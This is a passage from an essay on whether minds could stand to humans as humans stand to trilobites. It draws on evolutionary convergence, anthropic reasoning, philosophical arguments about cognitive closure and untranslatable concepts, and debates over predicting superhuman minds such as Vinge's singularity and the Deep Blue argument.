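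Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments involving 17 species and found that populations with similar histories usually evolve in similar ways, especially in their overall fitness. Even populations with somewhat different histories can converge. In one experiment, Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations and founded 36 new populations that had to live on maltose, another sugar. Their fitness varied widely at first but was almost equal after 1,000 generations. However, the longer populations have been evolving apart, the less they seem to converge. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a later study of starving bacteria, reports frequent contingency as well as parallelism. Both can occur because the same mutations can keep recurring but help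 only bacteria that already carry certain others.

The visitor would have learned from experiments like these that she could often predict a result, such as faster growth on glucose, without predicting the mutations behind it, and that an important new ability could surprise her. And the lineages in the Cambrian sea would diverge for half a billion years.

### Clever animals and the one technological species

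Brains are the most relevant result of evolution since the Cambrian for this question. Mussini (2023) reviews the evidence from fossils and living animals in *Children of time*. Flexible problem-solving and tool use evolved separately in primates, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses. Most of these animals also live in complex societies. Palaeontologists often compare their brains by the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants that lived about 35 million years ago, had a quotient of about 0.2, while some dolphins today reach 4 or 5.

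Nearly all of this happened in the last 66 million years, more than 400 million years after the visit. A visitor inspecting Cambrian brains would have found little hint of it. The octopus's ancestors at that time probably had a simple ring of nerve tissue around the gullet, as the nautilus has today.

Mussini argues that clever animals would eventually have appeared even if evolution had no general tendency to favour them. Relative brain size can't fall below zero but has plenty of room to rise, so if it changes at random in each lineage, the highest value yet reached tends to increase with time. Mussini also thinks the number of species has grown roughly exponentially, which would have created more and more lineages in which clever animals could evolve, though other palaeontologists dispute this growth. If Mussini is right, the visitor could have predicted that clever animals would appear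 sooner or later, but not which ones.

Only humans have built a technological civilisation and, as far as anyone knows, only humans have language and representational art. No other lineage was obviously close to doing the same. In 1982, Dale Russell and Ron Séguin imagined a "dinosauroid", an intelligent descendant of the troodontids, small bird-like dinosaurs with large brains for dinosaurs. But Mussini points out that troodontids' brains were about as large, relative to their bodies, as those of an ostrich or a chicken. Even Conway Morris, despite his confidence in convergence, thinks there is a "yawning chasm" between human and animal minds that the standard accounts fail to explain.

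Mussini nevertheless doubts that the last stretch was a serious obstacle, because our ancestors covered it in less than ten million years after splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees. But this evidence comes only from the lineage that succeeded, and several other clever lineages have had just as long without producing language or civilisation.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The visitor can't conclude that intelligence will probably evolve on Earth just because it evolved on her own planet. People can't draw that kind of conclusion from their own existence either. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by comparing two hypotheses. On one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, and on the other, it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Whichever is true, all evolved beings who ask how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their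 own planet. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will never meet anyone with a losing ticket, however long the odds were.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom consider two main theories. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses in which more observers like you exist.

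To illustrate the difference, they imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. After heads, everyone would be in those rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred would be. Under SSA, the odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of 100/101. Under SIA, you should start by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel out, so heads has a probability of 1/2.

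If we use SSA and take the reference class to be all evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, because under both, all such beings will find that intelligence evolved on their planet. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from so little observation, and anyone who does object needs other evidence to decide between the hypotheses.

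Octopuses, crows and elephants provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Every observer must find intelligence in its own species, but it need not find clever animals on other branches of the family tree. Their existence suggests that there was no enormous obstacle between the first nervous systems and a brain like a crow's, though the step from there to human intelligence may still have been hard. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for these animals: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to ours is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

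The lack of a second technological species isn't conclusive either. Humans have spread across the planet and driven many species to extinction, and no other human species survives. The first technological species on a planet may usually prevent a second from evolving.

### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared roughly halfway through the sun's life of about 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to a star's lifetime. If that time were much shorter, he argued, intelligence should have appeared long ago. He concluded that it is probably much longer, so most planets like Earth never produce intelligence. On this view, our ancestors passed through one or more "hard steps", which Carter defines in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as "against the odds within the allowed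 time".

In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. So on planets where all the steps happen in time, the last one comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Our arriving halfway through would therefore fit a single hard step. But Mills and colleagues cite more recent estimates that life on Earth has only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. That puts our arrival 70 to 80% of the way through, which fits three or four steps better than one.

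The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Four of these five had already happened by the time of the visit. So even if Carter was right and all five were hard, only one improbable step remained.

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, several of these developments had to wait until the planet's surface had changed enough to allow them, which is why humans arrived late. They do not claim that they have refuted Carter's model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. If they are right, a visitor who could forecast changes in the air and oceans could have worked out when intelligent animals would become possible. Mussini, however, doubts that the environment was the main constraint on brains after the Cambrian, and thinks that evolution mostly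 needed time to produce enough variety. Both accounts make intelligence like ours more probable than Carter's does, but neither is supported by a second known case of such intelligence.

### What the visitor could have predicted

We know about later convergences, but the visitor does not. Eyes, brains and tool use may have been likely to evolve without her having any way to know it. She must rely on physics, on the animals around her and on her experiments. On that basis, these are some predictions she might have made, from the safest to the most hopeless:

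- Animals will see, hunt and learn. She could have been almost certain of this, because Cambrian animals already saw and hunted, and some could probably learn. Optics would also have led her to expect more lineages with camera eyes. A trilobite's failure to predict any of this really was due to its own limitations.
- Some animals will have large brains and solve unfamiliar problems. This was a reasonable bet, since learning was already useful and there was plenty of time left. But she could not have known that it would take more than 400 million years, or that relatives of *Pikaia* and of snails would do better at it than the arthropods.
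- Some animal will have a language. She could have described language and explained its advantages, but it was doubtful whether any animal would evolve it. So far as we know, it has happened on Earth only once.
- Some animal will do mathematics. This was at least as doubtful, because advanced mathematics probably needs language or something similar. If she had assumed that it would happen, though, she could have predicted some of the results, such as that there is no largest prime number.
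- Some animals will speak Portuguese and play cricket. She had no chance of predicting this. Even a well-informed human in the year 1000 could not have predicted cricket.

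## Are there thoughts that no human could think?

The visitor in the Cambrian could not have predicted cricket, but she would have understood it if somebody had explained the rules. Some philosophers think there may be facts that no human could grasp, however long a teacher tried to explain them. If another mind could grasp them, that would support premise 2, the claim that some possible minds stand to us as we stand to trilobites.

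Facts that no human could conceive of differ from facts that nobody can find out. Wolpert imagines a dinosaur named Bob, who lived 90 million years ago where Wolpert's house now stands. Everyone understands the question of how many cells Bob had, even though nobody will ever know the answer.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for this kind of limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind *M* cognitively closed to a property *P* if and only if *M*'s procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of *P*. A mind can be closed to a theory in the same way. Closure is relative to a type of mind and does not make the property less real. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, and armadillos presumably cannot grasp elementary arithmetic.

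Being unable to perceive something is less limiting than being unable to conceive of it. People can't see ultraviolet light, but physicists have a concept of it. McGinn describes a mind that can't form concepts of things it can't perceive. He calls it a Humean mind, after David Hume, who held that all ideas are copies of sense impressions. A Humean mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it might notice that sugar disappears in hot tea but would never understand where the sugar goes. A creature may therefore recognise a problem that it could never solve.

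McGinn took this general view partly from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1975 divided questions into problems, which human minds have the means to solve, and mysteries, which they don't. Chomsky reasoned that evolution produced our minds as well as our bodies, so what makes a mind good at some tasks can make it bad at others, just as a body built for running is no good at flying. He has also pointed out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turn depends on prime numbers.

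For McGinn, the main mystery is how a brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks we have no way to form a concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows us only things and processes in space, and McGinn can't imagine one that would make consciousness intelligible. He thinks scientists form concepts of things they can't see by extending what they have already observed, as when they conceived of molecules as very small objects. He concludes that theories that explain observations of the brain will never need to mention consciousness or the property that explains it.

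This argument relies heavily on what McGinn can't imagine. Physicists have learned to use quantum mechanics although many still find it baffling, so people might one day have the correct theory of consciousness and still feel that something is missing. McGinn himself recalls that John Locke thought humans could never attain the true science of matter, and concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

His case is stronger for experiences themselves. Like Nagel, he holds that humans cannot conceive of a bat's sonar experience, and he uses such examples to argue against the idea that a mind that can have any concepts at all can have every concept. But even if he is right, these examples concern what an experience is like, only one of the four kinds of understanding, so they don't show that there are explanations we cannot understand.

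### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel defended a broader claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that there might be aspects of reality of any kind that humans could never conceive. He began with people whose mental age remains nine throughout their lives, who can never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof, though other people can. If everyone were like this, they could still talk, trade and perhaps do some simple science, and Maxwell's equations would still be true. Nagel then imagined beings who stand to us as we stand to these people. We can't say what such beings would know, but the idea that they could exist seems to make sense.

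Nagel's nine-year-olds are much closer to ordinary adults than a trilobite is, because they have a language and can reason about other minds. His example shows that such creatures can still be unable to grasp an important truth. He leaves open how likely it is that ordinary adults are in the same position.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we can't even make sense of a radically different system of concepts, or "conceptual scheme". His targets included Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics so alien that nobody could match it up with English. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, remarks that Whorf nevertheless used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences mean. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

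1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language. Two people have different schemes only if we cannot translate one person's language into the other's.
2. To treat sounds as speech, we must credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we could hardly do so without translating the words. This makes it doubtful that anything could show us a language that we cannot translate at all. Davidson does not want to win by definition, though, so he considers other ways to recognise a language.
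3. Perhaps a language is whatever organises the world or experience. But someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. If an alien language arranges the same things as ours, it has words for those things, and a translator can start there.
4. Perhaps a language is whatever fits experience. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
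5. We have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for German, say, to imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that sentence translates the first. So "true but untranslatable" gives us no test for an alien scheme.

Davidson then turns to languages that we can translate in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, a boat whose smaller mast stands in a different place. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged the mast's position. You can do this only because you assume he is right about most things. Davidson calls this assumption charity and says that nobody can interpret a stranger without it. Where some disagreement remains, nothing forces us to attribute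 it to the stranger's concepts rather than his beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own.

Nagel replied by returning to the nine-year-olds. One of them wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand. Another, who has worked out Davidson's argument for himself, tells him that this is meaningless. We know that the first is right, and if his words can be true, so can ours when we wonder the same thing. Nagel considered Davidson's view a kind of idealism because it makes what there could be depend on what we could think. Davidson's defenders can answer that we know the nine-year-old is right only because we understand Maxwell's equations, and nobody can tell us the same about ourselves. This is a good point about evidence, but the nine-year-old's suspicion was true whether or not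 anyone was there to confirm it.

Davidson also says in passing that he will neglect cases where translation works in only one direction, and these are the cases that matter here. A being might speak perfect English to us and use something else among its own kind. Its English would be excellent evidence that the other sounds were a language too, even if we never translated a word of them. Parents and young children are a mild human example, since parents can put everything a two-year-old says into their own words but can't put a mortgage agreement into the child's. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias makes a related criticism, though he doesn't want to revive the view that Davidson attacked. He argues that the ban on mutually untranslatable languages is incompatible with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve.

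Davidson's argument is more convincing against the idea of a totally alien mind. If a creature shared none of our beliefs and dealt with none of the same objects, it is hard to see why we would credit it with thoughts. His argument also allows for languages to grow. The two-year-old will eventually understand mortgages, and English had no word for electrons until the 1890s. So it matters whether human language and thought could grow to include any possible concept.

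### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, believes that humans could think any thought. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" and defends what we may call explanatory universality, the claim that a mind able to explain anything at all can, given time and memory, understand whatever can be understood. On this view, there is no threshold above the one that separates us from other animals.

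Deutsch finds support in the theory of computation. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas explains the central result, which Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on an endless tape according to a finite set of rules. He showed that the rules of any such machine can be written on the tape, and that a single "universal" machine can read them and compute whatever the original machine would. People have since built universal machines out of cogs and silicon chips. With enough time and memory, each can run any program the others can.

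Deutsch takes it as a principle of physics that a universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. An alien's brain is a physical object, so a universal computer could do whatever that brain does when it understands something. People can follow the rules of a universal computer with pencil and paper, and can build machines that follow them faster. He concludes that the alien can be ahead of us only in speed and memory, which technology can supply. He thinks anyone who believes some explanations are forever beyond us is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

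No known physical process clearly violates his principle, but nobody has proved it. Even if the principle is true, the argument has a gap.

### From simulating to understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters in a rulebook and passes back answers that a native speaker would find sensible. Searle used the story to argue that computers do not understand anything. Some of his critics say that the man, the rulebook and the paper together understand Chinese. Agüera y Arcas recalls Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a storm will not leave us all wet, but he thinks that minds are different, because a machine that simulates a calculation really does calculate.

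Both sides of the Chinese room debate agree that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, which is a problem for Deutsch's argument. If a woman simulated an alien physicist by hand, the physicist's understanding might exist somewhere in her papers, but she would not have acquired it. The simulation would also be extremely slow. A human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections between its neurons. If the alien's brain had as many, and simulating one second of its thought took only one step per connection, she would need more than three million years at one step per second.

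A defender of Deutsch could argue that understanding is a program, and that a human brain could learn to run it rather than only work through its steps on paper. That may be true, but it is a claim about brains that Turing's theorem doesn't establish. A clerk who can carry out any computation on paper still can't see ultraviolet light, because his visual system detects only certain wavelengths. The part of his brain that forms concepts might likewise be able to form only certain kinds.

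The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2025), in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, makes a similar distinction between what brains do and computation in general. A general computation may need unlimited time and storage, but a brain has a fixed number of neurons. Adults can hold only about five to seven items in working memory, which we use while thinking something through, and Wolfram says this is no doubt one reason people can't usually run programs in their heads. Brains cope by finding shortcuts, as when an astronomer predicts where Mars will be in ten years without tracing its path day by day. Many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to go through every step. A computer can do this and produce an answer that gives nobody any insight.

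Mathematicians have encountered something like this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements. People understand the strategy of the proof, but many were disappointed that it didn't show them *why* the theorem is true in a way they could grasp. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) is an attempt to find the natural limits of human mathematics by estimating human intellectual abilities and the complexity of the things mathematicians investigate. On that approach, a truth might be out of reach simply because every route to it is too long or complicated for us.

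Writing helps a good deal because it lets people store far more than they can remember. They still have to take it in a few items at a time, but they can learn to treat a group of items as one, as a fluent reader sees a word where a beginner sees six letters. Wolfram has seen this among users of his programming language, who spend months or years getting used to particular cases and then often grasp the general idea quite quickly. They can usually move up only one level of abstraction at a time, but he finds that most of the higher levels don't feel different in kind once he understands them. This gives some support to Deutsch's view. Twelve-year-olds now learn algebra, which was once a subject for specialists, even though human brains haven't grown.

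A library is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look up. Wolfram suggests that some discoveries come from noticing that an idea from one field, such as relativity, fits another, such as evolution, and for that a single mind must know both. Time is also limited. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), a paper about what science can achieve, raises the possibility that people must solve a certain problem to preserve the conditions for solving any problem. If they are too slow, they will never solve it. So the condition "given time and memory" can be hard to meet. By Deutsch's standard, humans could understand an explanation that took ten thousand years of schooling, even though no one would live long enough to learn it.

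### Larger brains and the last transition

Wolfram also considers what a brain with a thousand times as many neurons as ours might do. Human languages have about 30,000 common words each. Artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brains, can already form millions of internal groupings that resemble concepts, and most of these have no name. A larger brain might have a word for many things that we need a phrase to describe, and might follow sentences too deeply nested for us. It might also control more things at once. Wolfram says people learned to fly helicopters but could not control quadcopters until computers took over most of the work.

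He compares a human listening to such a mind with a dog overhearing a conversation about philosophy and catching an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects that the larger mind could give us a rough, simplified version of what it meant, which nobody can do for the dog. His main evidence is that artificial networks have passed several thresholds in ability as they have grown. This makes another threshold above human brains plausible, but doesn't show what lies beyond it.

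In a Philosophy Now article that treats language as the last major transition in evolution, James Miles says he thinks natural selection will never produce anything much cleverer than us. He describes two limits on intelligence. The first is that cleverer primates are better at cheating each other, which keeps their groups small and restricts how intelligent they become. Chimpanzees, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Humans passed this limit when shared ideas began to hold together groups of thousands. The second limit, Miles argues, is that selection no longer favours greater intelligence because culture now holds groups together, and the same will be true of any talking species on any planet.

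Natural selection continued after culture began. Many adults can digest milk because their ancestors kept cattle, and that ability spread within the last ten thousand years. Even if Miles is right about intelligence, his second ceiling applies to what evolution will produce, whereas premise 2 is about *possible* minds, including any that somebody builds. The ceiling also doesn't establish which thoughts we can think, because a species could stop getting cleverer long before it could understand everything.

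Wolpert draws almost the opposite lesson from the same theory of major transitions, which John Maynard Smith developed with Eörs Szathmáry. In several of these transitions, individuals joined into a larger unit that could process information in new ways, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Wolpert presumes that such transitions will continue and produce collective minds far more capable than ours.

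### Wolpert on the cost of intelligence

Wolpert makes the most detailed case for limits on human thought. He begins by asking why high intelligence is so rare. He doubts that complexity is the obstacle, because evolution has produced eyes and immune systems many times, and he suggests that the drawbacks of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits. For their weight, brains use more energy than almost any organ except the heart and liver. We should therefore expect our ancestors to have had just enough intelligence to live as social omnivores in the woods and grasslands of Africa. If a complete account of reality requires an ability that neither helped them survive nor came as a side effect of one that did, we probably lack it.

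This argument proves less than it appears to. People can do particle physics, though nobody on the savanna needed it. Wolpert recognises the difficulty and suggests that tools and culture extended our original abilities, which let us build better tools, and so on. He adds that this process may have enlarged the abilities we already had without adding new kinds. That may be true, but if abilities that evolved for hunting and gossip have taken us as far as particle physics, their origin doesn't tell us their limits. A general ability to explain things could be the sort of side effect for which he makes an exception.

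### Laplace's rule

Wolpert adds a statistical argument. No other species on Earth can fully comprehend reality, since none can understand our science. Ours is the only species we can't classify. He applies an admittedly crude argument similar to Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the next case from past ones, which suggests that we probably can't fully comprehend reality either.

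Let *p* be the unknown proportion of species that lack full comprehension, and suppose that at the outset every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If we examine *n* species and all of them lack it, the chance that the next one does too is the average of *pⁿ⁺¹* divided by the average of *pⁿ*:

[1/(*n* + 2)] / [1/(*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After one species the chance is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10. After a million it is 1,000,001/1,000,002, or about 0.999999. Wolpert speaks of billions of species, which would bring the chance even closer to 1.

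The rule works only if the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. We can test whether humans do by applying the rule to a question whose answer we know. The same million species have no science of any kind, so the rule gives a probability of 0.999999 that humans have none either. But humans do have science, so they are plainly not a random draw in this respect, and having some science is surely relevant to whether a species could ever have a complete one. If we count only other species that have science, *n* is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, which is the assumption we started with.

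The million failures are not independent either. If beetles, herrings and oaks all fail because they have no language, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a million. None of this shows that humans can comprehend everything, only that counting other species' failures doesn't help settle the question.

### The limits of language and mathematics

Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of human thought. He observes that every statement in mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human conversation has the same form, and so does physics, because it relies on mathematics. He thinks it would be remarkably lucky if the medium our ancestors used to talk to each other could also express all of reality. Our success in describing the world this way may not show that it can, since an ant might be just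 as impressed by how well scent trails describe the world.

Wolpert gives a similar reading of category theory, a branch of mathematics that treats almost every other branch as a variation on one simple structure of objects and arrows between them. Many mathematicians find this beautiful and take it as a sign that mathematics itself is simple. Wolpert suggests that the simplicity may reflect mathematicians more than mathematics.

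Wolpert then tries to imagine mathematics with proofs that never end, or proofs whose steps form a continuous line instead of a list. Logicians already study infinitely long sentences, but they do so in finite articles. Wolpert says they are only pointing at such things and cannot hold them in mind. This sets a high standard for thinking about something. Nobody can hold all the digits of pi in mind, yet a schoolchild who knows that pi is a circle's circumference divided by its diameter understands what pi is.

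Some evidence also suggests that finite strings of symbols are more than a habit of speech. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover the same problems. No comparable result is known for scent trails. Wolpert could reply that Turing and Church were both humans writing symbols on paper, and it is hard to see what argument from either side would settle the matter.

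Wolpert also discusses Gödel's theorem. It applies to any consistent set of axioms (basic assumptions) that is strong enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical rule, and it shows that some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the stronger system will have unprovable truths of its own, however many times they repeat this. One might imagine minds that use stronger axioms to prove what we can't. Wolpert later sets such examples aside because if we can describe a limit this clearly, we can conceive of what lies beyond it, and he is looking for something we could not even describe. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, lacks even the notion of a question. Wolpert asks whether we similarly lack other tools that are just as basic to understanding reality.

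The obvious objection is that nobody could ever find out. Wolpert proposes several ways in which we might:

- Build a computer that can do what no Turing machine can, and use it to investigate the question.
- Extend our own minds with devices connected to the brain or with better external tools.
- Learn to communicate with other minds on Earth, such as whales, or even forests if trees turn out to communicate.
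- Ask extraterrestrials.
- Ask biological successors of ours, whether they evolve or we design them.
- Ask artificial successors.

These proposals are hopes more than experiments, because nobody knows how to build the computer in the first one and most of the others depend on finding or creating someone to ask. If such a being told us that there are things we could never conceive, we would understand the answer but have only its word for it. If it cured a disease that our doctors could not, we would know that it knew more than we did, but not that we were unable to learn the same thing. We would have evidence of that only if it tried hard to teach us and kept failing. Researchers have already begun trying to teach people concepts taken from machines.

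As an example of the last proposal, Wolpert expects that AI systems will soon make agreements with each other through smart contracts, programs that carry out their terms automatically. Since a contract can be any program, he says, humans will be unable even in theory to work out what such systems will do. But Turing proved only that no single method can predict what *every* program will do, and people can often work out what a particular program does. The same limit applies to the AI systems themselves, and since we can state it, it is not the kind of limit Wolpert was looking for.

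### Size or a missing faculty?

Premise 3 is that the trilobite fails because of the size of the gap, not because it lacks any power to reason about minds. McGinn and Wolpert give this little support. McGinn thinks we can't understand consciousness because of how we form concepts, and that it will still stump our descendants, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they rely on perception and introspection. Wolpert's paramecium can't ask questions at all. In both cases a faculty is missing, and greater size alone would not supply it.

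If Deutsch is right, premise 3 is false, because a universal explainer could eventually catch up with any mind. But he can conclude from Turing's work only that people and their machines could eventually *compute* whatever an alien brain computes, provided that Deutsch's principle of physics holds. We still don't know whether any person could understand the result, so he has not refuted the premise.

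Wolfram comes closest to defending the idea that a mind could be wholly incomprehensible to us, since in his account a mind's size makes it harder to follow. But he expects our understanding to decline gradually, and he expects us to keep receiving simplified explanations. Nagel's nine-year-olds show that a creature can reason about minds and still be unable to think some thoughts. They would still understand some of what a physicist does, such as why she is running after a bus, even though they could not follow her equations.

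## Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one?

A person who can't follow a physicist's equations may still be able to predict what she will do, or at least what she will achieve. The fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that people could do this with minds greater than their own. He came to the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety wiki Arbital, opens with his recollection of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

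In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity, by analogy with the mathematical term for a place where a smooth, simple model fails, but he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the email list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collects the results.

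The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "singularity" covered three separate claims:

- Verticality: technology will at some point advance extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody will create minds greater than human ones.
- Unpredictability: beyond a certain point, we can't know what will happen.

Someone can accept the first two claims and reject unpredictability, which Bostrom considered a very strong claim. It means that we cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not only that we know little about it now. If that were true, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world that followed. This shows how much the claim would commit us to, but not that it is false.

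Bostrom also suggested predicting a superintelligence's behaviour by asking who is likely to build it and what they want. Unless the builders made a serious mistake, he thought, it would have the values they gave it and the power to reshape the world to fit them. The method depends heavily on the builders making no mistake. Bostrom also admitted that someone who knew the superintelligence was maximising pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. In that last sense, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, though we might still predict much of their behaviour.

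Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish example. He denied that creatures can be ranked on a single scale, with each baffled by anything far enough above it. In his view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish, like the pebble beneath the chess player, fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Hanson also claimed that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a large collection of common-sense facts written in formal logic. This example is weaker because a program can store a statement and draw conclusions from it without understanding it, as the dispute about Searle's Chinese room illustrates.

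In his replies, Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Only a small part of what happens in a human mind is conscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of its unconscious processing. A human who was told this being's hunches might easily follow its decisions, but could not predict the hunches.

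Vinge also defended a milder claim, that progress in a world with superhumans would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He thought this was "still very credible". In a post titled *Singularity* (1998), Hanson found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable", but nine days later he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The milder claim is easier to defend because it leaves open how much less we will know, and about what. Vinge himself said that if superintelligence arrived gradually, speculating about it would be a matter of life and death, which makes sense only if people can learn something by speculating.

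### Finney's insects

The programmer Hal Finney takes up the comparison with insects in his first post to the email list in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He points out that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand humans proves little. He therefore looks at what insects can do. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids predators, so its behaviour embodies a simple model of the world, even if it has no thoughts. Finney asks whether that model works as well for humans as for everything else.

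Finney thinks insects can anticipate humans reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, who do sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans, often to our detriment. Finney concludes that we too might predict some simple aspects of what posthumans do, even if most of their thoughts were far beyond us.

Insects' success at escaping people is good evidence that a weaker mind can predict something about a stronger one, but it isn't very reassuring. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, died out in the 1940s after the city spread over its habitat. It presumably fled from approaching people as well as any other butterfly, but its model of danger didn't include housing developments. Insects also owe their successes to natural selection, which removed those whose behaviour didn't work over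 many generations. People meeting a superior mind for the first time would have no such preparation, though unlike insects they could think about it in advance.

### If you could foresee every move

There is a simple argument that nobody can fully predict the actions of a stronger mind. It usually features Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* give the score as 3.5–2.5. The argument goes like this:

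1. Suppose you could always tell which move Deep Blue would make.
2. You could then make that move yourself whenever you were in the same position.
3. So you could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But you can't play that well.

Therefore you can't always tell which move Deep Blue would make.

*Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argues that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself.

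The word "always" is important because the argument still allows a weaker player to predict many of a stronger player's moves. Even a beginner can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, for example when it has only one legal way out of check. Suppose a strong amateur can predict nine moves in ten. If each prediction is independent of the others, his chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and one of the moves he misses may decide the game.

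The argument also applies to the smallest gap in ability. If you could foresee every move of a player slightly better than you, you would already be as good as she is. So the argument doesn't support premise 3, the claim that the trilobite fails because of the size of the gap. Every week, millions of club players face opponents whose moves they can't always foresee, and they usually understand a move quite well once they have seen where it leads.

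Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the restriction that the person predicts "without machine aid". Anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could have predicted most of its moves by giving the copy the same position and the same amount of time. Someone with only pencil and paper could have done this in principle, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play.

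In chess, knowing the right move is also enough to play it, because anyone can move a piece. Elsewhere, acting often takes strength, skill or money as well as knowledge. A tennis coach may know exactly where her player will serve on match point without being able to hit the serve herself. The argument doesn't apply in such cases, because you can foresee an action without being able to match it.

An unpredictable mind isn't necessarily a superior one. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that searches among options that humans find hard to think about. We might be unable to predict its choices even if it were less competent than we are. Similarly, a beginner's moves sometimes surprise chess grandmasters because it is hard to guess which mistake the beginner will make.

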